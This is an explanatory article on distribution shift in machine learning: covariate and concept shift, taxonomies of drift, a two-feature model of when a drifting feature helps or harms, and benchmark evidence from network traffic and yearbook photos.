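# Drift, Seasonal Cycles and Late-Onset Divergence: Testing Predictive Features Against Shifts Absent from the Training Data

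## Predictors, features and data that change over time

A predictor is a rule that takes measurements of a case and returns a guess about something not yet known, such as whether an email is spam, what a house will sell for, or whether a flight will arrive late. In machine learning, a program learns the rule from past cases with recorded outcomes. The rule is then applied to later cases, by which time the world may have changed. Researchers call a mismatch between the past and later cases *dataset shift* or *distribution shift*, and many call it *drift* when it develops over time. Some changes move steadily in one direction, some recur every year or every week, and some begin only after training has ended. Any of them can make a measurement that once improved the predictor's guesses useless, or cause it to make them worse.

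### Features, weights and the training window

A predictor's *features* are the measurements it uses, such as a word count, a sensor reading, or a value computed inside a neural network. It uses them to predict the *outcome*, which textbooks often call the label. The online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives the example of a contractor who clears drains and charges 350 dollars for three hours' work and 250 dollars for two. Anyone who sees both bills can work out that the contractor charges 100 dollars an hour plus 50 dollars for turning up. The number of hours is the feature, the bill is the outcome, and 100 is the *weight* on the feature.

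Real bills rarely fit this neatly, because other things affect them too. A learning program therefore searches for weights that keep the prediction errors small overall. When the outcome is a number, the program usually minimises the average squared difference between prediction and outcome, a method called *least squares*.

The past cases come from some stretch of time, the *training window*, such as a month of card payments or ten years of weather. The program learns only from these cases, and in the simplest arrangement the weights then stay fixed until somebody retrains the predictor. In *Learning under Concept Drift*, Žliobaitė (2010) describes another arrangement, in which each outcome becomes known soon after the prediction and joins the historical data, so an engineer can rebuild the predictor at every step. Even then, most methods need to assume that the next case comes from the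 same source as the most recent ones, an assumption Žliobaitė calls "rarely explicitly stated".

### What a score on held-out data measures

The standard way to test a predictor before relying on it is to set aside a random part of the data, train on the rest, and score the predictor on the part set aside. This reveals whether the predictor has merely memorised its training cases. It can also estimate the error rate precisely. For a predictor that sorts cases into categories, 10,000 held-out examples are enough to estimate the error rate to within about one percentage point, with roughly 95% confidence.

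The held-out score is precise only as an estimate of error on further cases from the same distribution as the held-out ones, which came from the training window. Textbooks assume that training and test examples are drawn independently from one distribution. *Dive into Deep Learning* says that without some assumption of that sort, "we would be dead in the water". A random split also mixes the months together, so a held-out case from March sits among training cases from the same March. The score therefore measures how well the predictor handles new cases from the period it was trained on.

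A random split is sometimes the right test. *Beyond IID* (2026), which introduces a benchmark for predictions from tabular data, gives the example of two people with the same payment records. Alice wants to identify which past payments were fraudulent so that investigators can follow them up. Her training and test cases come from one historical pool and are interchangeable, so a random split suits her. Bob wants to stop fraud as it happens. His predictor will only be used on payments later than those it was trained on. A random split would make it look better than it is, so he needs test cases from a later period than his training cases.

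*Aeolus* (2025), which presents a dataset of flight delays, compares random splits with splits by time. Random splits raised AUC by 0.057 on average. AUC is the chance that a predictor ranks a randomly chosen delayed flight above a randomly chosen flight that wasn't delayed, and guessing scores 0.5. A plain neural network scored 0.645 with a random split and 0.600 with a split by time, so about a third of its apparent advantage over guessing disappeared. The same network's accuracy barely changed (0.688 against 0.689), so how much a random split inflates a predictor's score depends partly on the measure used.

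Bob's mistake is easy to make without noticing, because many datasets don't look like records over time. *Towards Improved Research Methodologies for Industrial AI* (2025) describes an industrial dataset in an ordinary table that turned out to contain several drifts, although a random split had seemed the natural choice.

### Covariate shift and concept shift

The joint distribution of the features X and the outcome Y is the product P(X, Y) = P(Y|X)P(X), whose two parts can change separately. P(X) is the distribution of the features, or how often each kind of case occurs. P(Y|X) is the distribution of the outcome among cases with given features.

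*Covariate shift* is a change in P(X) while P(Y|X) stays the same. Statisticians call a feature a covariate. Suppose the contractor used to take small jobs and now takes ten-hour ones at the same prices. The distribution of hours has changed, but 100 dollars an hour plus 50 still gives the right bill.

*Concept shift* is a change in P(Y|X). The contractor still takes the same two- and three-hour jobs but now charges 120 dollars an hour, so every prediction is too low, by 40 dollars on a two-hour job and 60 on a three-hour one. Many papers call this concept drift, and some, such as *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025), a study of programs that track what students know, use that term only when P(X) stays the same. Finer classifications exist, but these two categories are enough for the arithmetic.

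Concept shift harms a predictor more directly, since P(Y|X) is what the predictor tries to learn. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026), a paper about warning systems for predictors that work on tables, tested an extreme case by swapping the outcome categories in the test data while leaving the features unchanged. Accuracy fell by 52 to 98 percentage points on nine of ten datasets, while a monitor that used only the features gave almost the same readings as before. Real changes are not expected to scramble every category at once, so the size of the fall is more an upper limit than a forecast.

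Covariate shift is harmless only if the predictor's rule is also right for the new cases. If the contractor had always given a discount after eight hours, a predictor trained only on short jobs could not have learned this. Its bills for ten-hour jobs would be too high, although the price list never changed. *Dive into Deep Learning* describes the same problem in a classifier that learns to tell cats from dogs in photographs and then has to sort cartoons.

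Which of the two has happened matters a good deal when choosing features, although Žliobaitė argues that it matters little in practice because the probabilities depend on each other and the predictor needs attention either way. A small model illustrates why it matters for feature choice.

### A model with two features

Let the outcome in month t be

Y = aS + g(t)U + noise.

S and U are independent features, each with mean 0 and variance 1 in every month. The noise is independent of both and has the same mean and variance. S has weight a in every month, while the true weight of U is g(t), which may vary from month to month. S is therefore a *stable feature*, meaning that its link to the outcome is the same in every period considered. U is also stable if g is constant over those periods. Because the features' distribution never changes, any change in g is pure concept shift.

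Suppose the training window covers several months with equally many examples in each, and least squares treats them all as one pool. Take any candidate predictor bS + wU. In month t it misses by

(a − b)S + (g(t) − w)U + noise.

To get the average squared error, square this and take the mean. The cross terms vanish because the three parts are independent and have mean 0, and each part has variance 1, which leaves

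(a − b)² + (g(t) − w)² + 1.

Averaged over the training months, the first term is smallest at b = a, so the program learns the correct weight for S. The second term becomes the average squared distance between w and the monthly values of g, which is smallest when w equals m, the mean of g over the training window. The program therefore gives U the weight m.

The lecture notes *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) describe the same effect in economic data, where the sensitivity of inflation to unemployment, or of a share to the market, changes over decades. If the true slope drifts, least squares returns roughly a variance-weighted average of its path, "a single number summarizing a moving target". In the two-feature model, the variance of U is the same in all months, so each month counts equally. If U had varied more in some months, those months would have pulled m towards their values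 of g.

With finite data, the learned weights scatter slightly around a and m. This adds an error on the order of the number of weights divided by the number of examples, or roughly 0.0002 for two weights and 10,000 examples. The rest of the arithmetic omits this error.

### When the changing feature helps

Put b = a and w = m into the formula. In month t the predictor's average squared error is (g(t) − m)² + 1. The 1 is noise that no predictor could remove. What remains is the *excess error*, the part that comes from weights that do not fit the month:

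excess error with U = (g(t) − m)².

*Beyond Discrepancy* (Brock and Nagler, 2026) uses the general version of this result, for any number of features, in which the error of a linear predictor is the noise variance plus a squared gap between the weights in use and the true ones. Because the gap is squared, small gaps add little error. When g is 0.1 away from m, the excess error is 0.01, which is hardly noticeable beside a noise variance of 1. At a distance of 0.5, it is 0.25.

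The alternative is a predictor that ignores U and uses aS alone. It misses by g(t)U plus noise, so

excess error without U = g(t)².

Ignoring U amounts to giving it the weight 0. The choice is between two fixed weights, m and 0, and whichever lies nearer to the true weight that month wins. Subtracting the two excess errors gives the gain from using U:

g(t)² − (g(t) − m)² = m(2g(t) − m).

If m is positive, this is above zero exactly when g(t) is above m/2. Under this half-weight rule, a feature with a positive learned weight helps only while its true weight is more than half the learned one. If m is negative, U helps while g(t) is below m/2. The table gives the errors in units of m², so it holds for a learned weight of any size.

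| True weight of U, g(t) | Excess error with U | Excess error without U | Gain from U |
|---|---|---|---|
| m | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| ¾m | 0.06 | 0.56 | 0.5 |
| ½m | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| ¼m | 0.56 | 0.06 | −0.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| −m | 4 | 1 | −3 |

A feature can therefore do harm while its link to the outcome is still real and positive, as in the row for ¼m. Someone who checks only whether U still correlates with Y would keep it. Once the link is gone, the monthly loss is as large as the monthly gain used to be. If the link reverses, the loss is three times that amount when g reaches −m.

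Over a set of months the bookkeeping is simple. The gain in a single month is a straight-line function of g(t), so the average gain depends on g only through its average. With G for the average of g over those months,

average gain from U = m(2G − m),

which is positive, for positive m, when G is above m/2. How wildly g swings around G makes no difference to this comparison. The swings do raise the average excess error, by the variance of g over those months, but they raise it by the same amount with U and without it. An average can of course hide individual months in which U did great damage, and a user who cares about the worst month needs the month-by-month rule.

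A random split takes its test cases from the training months, so G equals m and the formula gives an average gain of m(2m − m) = m², which is positive whenever m is not zero. Given enough data, such a test will therefore always favour keeping U, however g changes in the month after the window closes.

Giving U its own weight in each month avoids the problem for past months, if each month has plenty of examples. *Quantitative Methods in Finance* warns about the extreme case, in which every observation gets its own coefficients, so the fit is perfect but useless for forecasting. Even exact knowledge of every past g does not determine the next one. Predicting it requires an assumption about how g moves, and a constant m is the simplest such assumption.

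Two other changes are easy to confuse with a change in g. If the noise grows, both predictors' errors rise but the gain from U stays the same. If covariate shift raises the variance of U from 1 to v, the excess error becomes v(g(t) − m)². This is zero while g still equals m, consistent with Brock and Nagler's result that a change in the features alone does not alter the best weights of a correct linear model. Once g has moved away from m, the higher variance of U increases the excess error. Treating S and U as independent is also a simplification. If they were correlated, S could stand in for part of U, so a predictor that dropped U would lose less, but its weight on S would also go out of date.

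Steady drift, seasonal cycles and late-onset divergence are three shapes of the curve g(t). In steady drift, g moves in one direction over a long time, usually starting inside the training window, so m is already behind when training ends. In a seasonal cycle, g rises and falls at regular intervals, returning to earlier values, and m depends on which part of the cycle the window covers. In late-onset divergence, g is flat for the whole window, so m matches it exactly, and g changes only after the window closes. Until then, the data contain no evidence that U is less dependable than S.

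## How shifts over time are classified

Shifts can be classified by which part of the distribution changes, how the change unfolds over time, and how much of it appears in the training window. Researchers have debated the first two for decades, and as a result one term often has two or three meanings. Their taxonomies mostly leave out the training window because they describe a data stream rather than a predictor trained on part of it.

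### Which part of the distribution changes

In *Characterizing Concept Drift*, Webb, Hyde and colleagues (2015) set out to replace informal descriptions of drift with formulas. They call the joint distribution P(X, Y) at a given moment the *concept*, so any change in it counts as concept drift. Within concept drift, they distinguish *class drift*, a change in P(Y|X), from *covariate drift*, a change in P(X), and call either one *pure* when it happens without the other. Concept shift therefore corresponds to their class drift, and covariate shift to their pure covariate drift.

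Class drift may affect only some kinds of case, which Webb and colleagues call *subconcept drift*. For example, a new kind of fraud changes the probability of fraud only for payments that resemble it. In *full-concept drift*, the outcome probabilities change for every kind of case.

Three years earlier, Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012) had tried to standardize the terms with narrower definitions in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*. They classify problems by the direction of causation. In card fraud, the user's behaviour determines whether a payment is fraudulent, so the features cause the outcome. In medical diagnosis, the disease causes the symptoms, which serve as the features. They use *covariate shift* only for problems like card fraud. For problems like diagnosis, they define *prior probability shift*, in which P(Y), the share of each outcome, changes while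 P(X|Y), the mix of features among cases with a given outcome, stays the same.

Suppose 80% of people with flu cough and 20% of everyone else does. When 10% of patients have flu, 31% of those who cough have it. When 30% of patients have flu, the figure is 63%. Flu causes the same symptoms as before, but P(Y|X) has roughly doubled, so the two-way split classifies this as concept shift. It is still worth separating from other concept shifts, because updating the base rate is enough to repair the predictor. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (Prati and de Faria, 2026) separates them by monitoring recall and specificity. For the rule "a cough means flu", recall is the share of flu cases that the rule catches, and specificity is the share of flu-free patients that it correctly labels as flu-free. Both stay at 80% as flu spreads.

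Webb and colleagues object to both parts of the narrower definitions. Real tasks mix features that cause the outcome, result from it or share a cause with it, and many learning programs use only correlations anyway. They also consider it needlessly strict to require that P(X|Y) stay the same. In their example, products a and b arrive in equal numbers, and each has a defect rate of 10%. The maker then improves product a, and its rate falls to 5%. Its share of all defects drops from a half to a third, so P(X|Y) has changed and the case does not count as prior probability shift, although it looks like ordinary class drift.

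The point about causes is fair, but the product example doesn't support it. Webb and colleagues treat prior probability shift as another name for class drift, whereas Moreno-Torres and colleagues had defined it as a change in P(Y). In the example of the improved product, the features cause the outcome, P(Y|X) changes and P(X) stays the same, which is concept shift in the 2012 scheme. A task whose features include both causes and effects of the outcome is harder to classify under that scheme.

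Both factors can also change at once. Moreno-Torres and colleagues mention this case but set it aside as rare and, for the time being, "impossible to solve". Ten years later Bayram, Ahmed and Kassler (2022), in *From Concept Drift to Model Degradation*, wrote that the two often change together. Khan and Sadaoui (2026), in *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection*, list *mixed drift* as a standard type. Their example is card fraud, with holiday spending as the real drift (a change in P(Y|X)) and new fraud tactics as the virtual drift (a change in P(X) alone). These labels look reversed under their own definitions, since holiday spending mainly changes which payments arrive, and new tactics change which payments are fraudulent.

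Bayram and colleagues also collected the synonyms in use and grouped them by formula. Their tables list "concept shift" for any change in P(Y|X), for a change in P(Y|X) with P(X) constant, and for any sudden drift. They list "population drift" as a change in P(Y|X), while Moreno-Torres and colleagues list it as another name for covariate shift. Bayram and colleagues also found one definition of covariate shift that requires P(Y|X) to change, the reverse of the usual meaning. Recent papers also disagree. *When to Retrain* (2026), a comparison of retraining policies, reserves "concept drift" for a change in P(Y|X), while Gower-Winter, Groen and Krempl (2026), in *The Window Dilemma*, use it for any change in the process that generates the data. Readers therefore have to check which formula a paper means by each term.

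### Tracing a shift to its cause

Two shifts with the same formula can have different causes. *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (Barboza, Barddal and colleagues, 2026) classifies shifts by cause, using a *structural causal model*, a set of equations that each compute one variable from its direct causes plus random noise. A shift is a change in these equations, and its type depends on where the change occurs.

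- *Exogenous drift* changes the distribution of a variable that has no causes inside the model, such as the weather in a model of electricity demand.
- *Endogenous drift* changes the equation of an internal variable, so that one feature responds differently to another.
- *Target drift* changes the equation of the outcome itself, as when a new pricing rule alters how strongly demand responds to temperature.
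- *Confounder drift* changes a variable that influences both a feature and the outcome.
- *Structural drift* adds or removes a causal link, as when a tax begins to affect demand for a product that had depended only on its price.

Confounder drift is the least intuitive of these shifts. For example, severely ill patients may be more likely to receive a treatment and less likely to recover. If the proportion of severe cases changes, the observed link between treatment and recovery changes too, even though the treatment works as well as before at any given severity. If a model predicts recovery from treatment without data on severity, its weight on treatment will then be wrong.

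Barboza and colleagues pair exogenous drift with a change in P(X) and the other four types with a change in P(Y|X), but their own proofs imply exceptions. They show that endogenous drift leaves the outcome's distribution unchanged given all its direct causes. If the features include every direct cause and nothing that the outcome influences, a change elsewhere in the model is therefore pure covariate shift for the predictor. So whether a change counts as covariate or concept shift depends partly on which features are measured. Bayram and colleagues describe a program that predicts the Earth's temperature from place and date alone. Climate change makes the link it learned out of date, but if the program also measured the causes of warming, some of the same change would appear as new feature values.

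Barboza and colleagues built a generator, CaDrift, to find out what each type looks like in data, and ran it on three small hand-made causal graphs. Each stream had 20,000 examples with a sudden change every 2,000, and the generator returned to the original equations before each new change. They averaged the results over ten datasets for each graph and drift type, with linear and nonlinear equations.

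They tracked marginal divergence, conditional divergence and accuracy. For marginal divergence, they compared the features in sliding windows of 200 examples with the original features, using maximum mean discrepancy, a distance between two samples. For conditional divergence, they fitted one logistic regression to the current window and another to the original data, then used the Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure how far apart the two sets of outcome probabilities were. For accuracy, they used a Hoeffding tree, a decision tree that predicts each example and then learns from it.

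| Type of drift | Marginal divergence | Conditional divergence | Loss of accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exogenous | rises | rises | low to moderate |
| Endogenous | rises | rises | moderate to high |
| Confounder | rises | rises | moderate |
| Target | no change | rises | moderate to high |
| Structural | varies | varies | varies |

Barboza and colleagues conclude that each type of drift has a characteristic signature. The table supports this for target drift, the only type that changes the conditional divergence while leaving the marginal divergence flat. Exogenous, endogenous and confounder drift raise both divergences, and their accuracy losses overlap, so these measurements aren't enough to tell them apart. Barboza and colleagues also caution that a signature doesn't identify the mechanism behind it, especially when confounders go unmeasured.

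Conditional divergence rose under exogenous drift, which is odd because the equation for the outcome had not changed. The measurement method may be responsible. A logistic regression draws straight boundaries between classes, while the generator assigned classes by the nearest of several prototypes, which can produce crooked boundaries. When the features move to a new region, the best straight approximation changes even if the true boundary stays the same.

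Target drift can also have little effect on accuracy. In one graph, the outcome influenced some of the other variables, and the tree used them as proxies for it. As a result, target drift caused no substantial loss of accuracy when the equations were linear. Accuracy fell sharply when the generator cut the link from the outcome to one of those variables. When target drift coincided with another type, the other type's marginal signature remained and accuracy fell further than under either alone. The tree often recovered from these losses because it kept learning, which a predictor with fixed weights would not do.

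### How the change unfolds

To describe a shift's course in numbers, Webb and colleagues begin with D(t, u), a distance between the distributions at times t and u. They leave the choice of distance open and use the Hellinger distance, which runs from 0 to 1, in their experiments. Four measures follow:

Magnitude(t, u) = D(t, u)

Duration(t, u) = u − t

PathLen(t, u) = limit as n → ∞ of the sum, for k = 0 to n − 1, of D(t + k(u − t)/n, t + (k + 1)(u − t)/n)

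Rate(t) = limit as n → ∞ of n · D(t − 0.5/n, t + 0.5/n)

Magnitude depends only on the two end points. Path length is the sum of the distances over ever smaller steps, so it includes every detour. If D obeys the triangle inequality, path length is at least as large as magnitude. Path length divided by duration gives the average rate.

In the two-feature model, where only the weight of U changes, the gap between the weights at two times can serve as D. A weight that falls steadily from 1 to 0.4 over a year and one that drops from 1 to 0.4 overnight both have a magnitude and a path length of 0.6 over that year. They differ in duration, which is twelve months for the steady fall and almost zero for the drop, and in rate, which is 0.05 a month throughout the steady fall and zero for the other weight except at the jump. A weight that swings 0.3 either side of 0.7 and comes back over the year has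 a path length of 1.2 but a magnitude of zero, so comparing this January with last January would miss the cycle.

These measures apply to true distributions, and Webb and colleagues concede that in many real cases nobody can estimate those accurately at every point in time. Estimation error affects path length most. Suppose the weight never changes and 10,000 examples arrive each month. Monthly estimates of the weight scatter by about 0.01, and the differences between neighbouring months add up to a path length of roughly 0.12 over the year. Daily estimates scatter more and there are more of them, so they give a path length of about 22 for the same constant weight.

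Magnitude has a different limitation, because a large shift need not cause lasting harm. Webb and colleagues tested thirteen learning methods on 100 synthetic streams, each with a sudden change of known magnitude after 100,000 examples. Under pure class drift, bigger changes caused bigger jumps in error, but some methods recovered faster from a complete change than from a half-sized one. Under pure covariate drift, a Hoeffding tree ended up with a lower error after a larger drift. When they ran 1,000 pairs of streams for a million examples past the change, the tree did better on the drifted stream in 126 pairs and on the undrifted stream in 75, with ties in the rest. The likely reason is that the drift made some rare combinations of features common, which gave the tree enough examples to learn them.

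Webb and colleagues describe a stream as a series of stable concepts with periods of change between them. Drift is *abrupt* if the change from one stable concept to the next takes no longer than a chosen limit δ, as in a market crash, and *extended* if it takes longer, as in a recession. In *incremental drift*, the distribution moves steadily from the old concept to the new, never getting closer to the old one or farther from the new one. For instance, when banks issue cards with a new kind of chip, new types of fraud become more common until everyone has such a card.

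In *probabilistic drift* the old and new concepts alternate, and the chance of meeting the new one grows:

P_t = (1 − f_t) P_old + f_t P_new,

where f_t rises from 0 to 1 without ever falling. This happens when engineers replace a faulty sensor and switch between the two devices during testing. Drift can be both probabilistic and incremental, and it can be either without the other. *Recurring drift* means that an earlier concept comes back, as when somebody uses a phone app one way at home and another way at work. In *cyclical drift* a fixed series of concepts repeats in the same order, as the seasons do in a city's weather.

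The meaning of "gradual" is less settled. Webb and colleagues use it for any drift whose change over a chosen period stays under a chosen limit. Žliobaitė had already pointed out that it covers both a growing mixture of two sources and a series of small steps through many sources. *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (2026) uses it for the mixture, and *When to Retrain* uses it for a continuous interpolation between two concepts. Khan and Sadaoui, like *When to Retrain*, class seasons as recurring drift, but Žliobaitė counts them as drift only when their timing is uncertain, as with the summer peak in ice cream sales, which comes earlier or later depending on the weather.

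Webb and colleagues admit that their limits, such as δ, are subjective, and that many streams may not contain stable periods at all. The second problem matters more for steady drift and seasonal cycles. A smoothly varying cycle changes continuously, so under the strict definition it has no stable concepts to repeat. Webb and colleagues deal with this by treating the four seasons as the concepts and the transitions between them as incremental drift. A steady decline that hasn't ended yet has no new concept to move towards. *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* describes incremental drift as having no distinct before and after, and leaves it out of its benchmark.

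### Which changes are predictable

Webb and colleagues claim that, of all the types they define, only cycles with a fixed element are inherently predictable. The fixed element may be the length of the whole cycle, the length of each stable period or transition, or the time at which one of them begins. The seasons, for example, repeat every 365.24 days. A shop may hold one-day sales at irregular intervals, but each lasts 24 hours. In each case an observer can estimate the constant from past data and use it for prediction. A stock market crash has no such constant in its onset, duration or size.

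By that reasoning, drift at a constant rate ought to qualify. If a weight has fallen by 0.05 a month for a year, a forecaster can estimate the rate and check it every month, whereas a yearly cycle repeats only once a year. Webb and colleagues' definition of incremental drift doesn't require a constant rate. It allows the distribution to move at any speed, or to pause, as long as it doesn't turn back. Their claim is true of incremental drift as they define it, but not of drift at a constant rate. *DDG-DA* (2022) introduces a method for adapting forecasting models to "predictable concept drift", in which past movement of the data gives some indication of where they are going. The method forecasts the future distribution.

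A constant rate of drift is less useful than a constant period for predicting future shifts, because steady drift usually has to stop at some point. In the card example, fraud patterns stop drifting when the last customer gets a new card, and that date can't be predicted from the earlier rate. Cycles can also break, and Webb and colleagues assume no climate change when they use the weather as their example. A predictor with fixed weights benefits from either kind of regularity only if someone builds the forecast into it.

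### Where the three shifts belong

Steady drift and seasonal cycles describe how a change unfolds, and late-onset divergence describes when it starts relative to training, so it can overlap with the other two. For example, a steady decline that begins the day after the training window closes is both steady drift and late-onset divergence.

| Shift | What changes | How it unfolds | What the training window shows |
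|---|---|---|---|
| Steady drift | P(Y\|X), P(X) or both | Extended and incremental; magnitude grows along with path length | Usually part of the movement, including its direction |
| Seasonal cycle | P(Y\|X), P(X) or both | Cyclical, often with a fixed period; magnitude returns to zero after each full cycle while path length keeps growing | Many cycles, one cycle or a fragment, depending on the window's length |
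| Late-onset divergence | P(Y\|X), P(X) or both | Any form; abrupt in the simplest case | Nothing |

The first column of answers is the same for drift, seasonal cycles and late-onset divergence, so the two-feature model can fix it as a change in P(Y|X) alone and vary only the timing.

### How the window changes the answer

The last column of the table describes a change and a training window together. For example, a weight might swing between 0.1 and 0.9 over a year, while the training window covers only the three months around its steepest rise. In that window the weight climbs from 0.22 to 0.78 and stays within 0.012 of a straight line. With 10,000 examples a month, each monthly estimate is uncertain by about 0.01, so the curve is lost in the noise. Extending the line gives a weight of 1.35 three months after the window closes and 1.91 after six, but the true values are 0.78 and 0.22.

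A short segment of a time series can look the same whether it contains a real trend or a passing stretch of ordinary variation. *SiZer for time series* (2007) shows this with a series that appears to have a clear trend and a near copy cut from a much longer simulated series whose statistical properties never change. As a working rule, *Detecting Nonlinearity in Data with Long Coherence Times* treats a series as stationary only if the periods of its slowest rhythms are much shorter than the record. Pulsar rotation, an example in *Studies in Astronomical Time Series Analysis* (2020), is among the steadiest processes in astronomy, yet it slows over long periods and sometimes glitches over short ones.

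A longer window can make a trend harder to model. *Extreme Value Statistics of the Total Energy in an Intermediate Complexity Model*, a study of simulated atmospheric data, describes a "trend dilemma" in which a trend must be fast enough relative to the record to be detected, but slow enough that a simple model still fits it. In one test on the slowest trend, extrapolation in time gave completely wrong results.

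Even the magnitude of a drift depends on where an analyst divides the data. Gower-Winter and colleagues give the example of a variable whose average rises from 0 to 10 over 100 time steps. Analysts commonly measure such a change by splitting the record in half and comparing the halves, but here the two averages are only about 5 apart because each half mixes early and late values. Moving the split towards one end represents that end well and the other poorly. Gower-Winter and colleagues point out that Webb's measures have the same problem. Žliobaitė had similarly argued that types of drift can't be mutually exclusive, because the speed and severity of a change depend on the length of the period examined.

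The classification of a shift depends as much on when it starts as on its shape. Suppose the true weight of U has been 1 for years and falls to 0 on 1 June. This is late-onset divergence for a predictor whose training window closes on 31 May, but an abrupt drift inside the training data if the window closes on 30 June. Least squares on twelve months of pooled data ending in June gives U a weight of 11/12, or 0.92. The excess error from July onwards is then 0.84, only 16% lower than the error of 1 for the predictor trained a month earlier. The extra month does provide evidence of the change, because fitting June separately gives U a weight near zero.

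## Steady drift: a feature that loses its value little by little

In steady drift, the relationship between a feature and the outcome changes in one direction over a long time. The feature loses predictive value slowly, so no month looks much worse than the one before.

### An average of the past

Suppose the true weight of U in the two-feature model loses 1/48 every month and reaches zero in month 48:

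g(t) = 1 − t/48.

An engineer trains a predictor on months 1 to 24, with equally many examples in each month. Least squares gives U the average of g over the window. The numbers 1 to 24 average 12.5, so

m = 1 − 12.5/48 = 0.74.

The true weight passed through 0.74 in the middle of the window. By month 24 it is down to 0.5, so the learned weight is 0.24 too high on the day training ends. In month t the gap is

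m − g(t) = (t − 12.5)/48,

and the excess error is the square of the gap. The gap widens by the same 1/48 each month, but the excess error speeds up, rising by 0.010 in month 25 and by 0.030 in month 48.

The calculation works for any straight-line drift. If the true weight falls by r a month and the window has n months, the gap h months after the window closes is r(h + (n − 1)/2). The term (n − 1)/2 is the average age of the training data in the window's last month, 11.5 months in the example. Any delay between the window closing and the predictor's first use increases h.

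A random split gives almost no sign of this. Over months 1 to 24, the average excess error is 0.021 and the average gain from U is m², or 0.55. By month 30, the excess error is 0.133 and the gain has shrunk to 0.008. Under the half-weight rule, U helps only while its true weight is above 0.37. That weight is down to 0.354 in month 31, and from then on the predictor would do better without U.

### A shorter training window

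The engineer could instead train on months 19 to 24 alone. The learned weight is then 0.55, and U does no harm until month 35.

| Month | True weight of U | Excess error, trained on months 1–24 | Excess error, trained on months 19–24 | Excess error without U |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 0.500 | 0.057 | 0.003 | 0.250 |
| 30 | 0.375 | 0.133 | 0.031 | 0.141 |
| 31 | 0.354 | 0.149 | 0.039 | 0.125 |
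| 35 | 0.271 | 0.220 | 0.079 | 0.073 |
| 48 | 0 | 0.547 | 0.305 | 0 |

Discarding eighteen months of data keeps U useful for four more months. Discarding more would add little. U does harm once t exceeds 24 + c/2, where c is the average month of the window, so even in a predictor trained on month 24 alone, U does harm from month 37. Repeated retraining works much better. If the engineer retrains every month on the latest six months, the gap stays at 3.5/48, the excess error stays at 0.005, and U does harm only from month 45, by tiny amounts.

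A short window also leaves fewer examples, which raises the estimation error. Suppose U is the only drifting feature among many. In month 25, the six-month window has the lower error only if each month supplies more than about two examples per weight. A predictor with 500 weights would need about 1,000 examples a month.

Training a model only on the most recent data can help or hurt. In *Drift-Resilient TabPFN*, Helli, Schnurr and colleagues (2024) trained CatBoost, a program that combines many decision trees, either on all past periods or on the latest one alone, and scored it on later periods. Training on the latest period alone raised AUC from 0.613 to 0.684 on eight synthetic datasets but lowered it from 0.794 to 0.752 on ten real ones. The synthetic datasets had stronger shifts on average, so old data did more harm there.

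### A weight that follows the line

The engineer can also let the weight on U change with time by adding the product tU as a feature. The weight becomes α + βt, and least squares finds α = 1 and β = −1/48. Estimation error is then the only excess error in the months when the true weight follows this line. With 100 examples a month, the extrapolated weight for month 48 is uncertain by about 0.11, which adds roughly 0.011 to the squared error, while the fixed weight of 0.74 adds 0.547.

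Suppose the drift levels off, although months 1 to 24 contain no evidence that it will. The true weight falls to 0.375 in month 30 and stays there, while the extrapolated weight keeps falling. The extrapolated weight does worse than a fixed weight of 0.55 from month 39, and worse than one of 0.74 from month 48. In month 49 it turns negative, even though U still has a positive link to the outcome, and dropping U becomes the better choice. By month 60 its excess error is 0.39, compared with 0.14 without U.

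### Ten years of network traffic

Because g(t) is rarely known for real records, researchers look for steady drift by testing a predictor on data recorded progressively later than its training data. In *AnoShift*, Dragoi, Burceanu and colleagues (2022) did this with ten years of traffic logs from decoy machines at Kyoto University. They trained programs to detect unusual traffic using unlabelled data from 2006 to 2010, then tested them on held-out traffic from the same years, on traffic from 2011 to 2013, and on traffic from 2014 and 2015.

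Normal traffic from two years generally looked less alike the further apart the years were, and the detectors also did worse on years further from their training data. On 2014 and 2015 they did worse than random guessing. Attacks in those years resembled the normal traffic of the training years, so measurements that had once indicated a harmless connection now indicated an attack. In the two-feature model, this corresponds to a true weight that has changed sign. The detectors' performance fell abruptly, though, so the record may combine a steady drift with a jump near its end. Three broad test periods are too few to separate the two.

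### The drift matrix

Holzinger and Colletti (2026), in *Drift Happens*, used a much finer grid. They divided each dataset into K intervals of time. For every interval i they trained a model on all the data up to and including i, then scored it on every interval j. The resulting table, the *drift matrix*, has training cutoffs as rows and evaluation periods as columns:

M_ij = score of the model trained up to period i, tested on period j.

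For periods inside the training window they tested on the 30% of examples they had held out, and for later periods they used every example. Three averages summarise the matrix:

in-distribution score = average of M_ii

future score = average of M_ij over all cells with j > i

decay = in-distribution score − future score

When the score is an error, where lower is better, they reverse the subtraction, so positive decay always means a model does worse on later periods.

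They built matrices for three datasets. Yearbook contains 37,921 portraits of American high-school seniors from 1905 to 2013, divided into 104 yearly intervals, and the models predict whether the school recorded the student as male or female. They drew 300,000 reviews written between 2014 and 2023 from Amazon Reviews, grouped them by half-year, and had models predict the star rating from the text. They also took papers from 2000 to 2025 in seven subject categories from arXiv, the preprint repository, and had models assign the categories from titles and abstracts. The protocol loosely follows Wild-Time, an earlier benchmark for shifts over time.

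On Yearbook they compared several families of neural network. A *multilayer perceptron* receives the pixels as a flat list that doesn't show which ones are neighbours. A *convolutional network* looks for small local patterns and can recognise them anywhere in the image. They also tested encoders that other teams had trained on large image collections, freezing the encoders' weights and training only a final layer. The last column of the table, calculated from their scores, gives decay as a share of each model's lead over guessing, which scores about 50% because the two classes are nearly equal in size.

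| Model on Yearbook | In-distribution accuracy | Future accuracy | Decay in points | Share of lead over guessing lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest multilayer perceptron | 69% | 62% | 7 | 37% |
| Largest multilayer perceptron | 85% | 73% | 12 | 35% |
| Smallest convolutional network | 87% | 75% | 12 | 33% |
| Largest convolutional network | 93% | 79% | 14 | 32% |
| DINOv3-S, a frozen encoder | 66% | 58% | 8 | 50% |

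The ordering reverses when the loss in accuracy is measured in points. The convolutional networks have the highest in-distribution accuracy and lose the most, while the smallest multilayer perceptron starts low and loses the least. The largest convolutional network still has the best future accuracy of all 21 models, 17 points above the steadiest one, so someone choosing a model for an unknown future year would pick it despite its decay.

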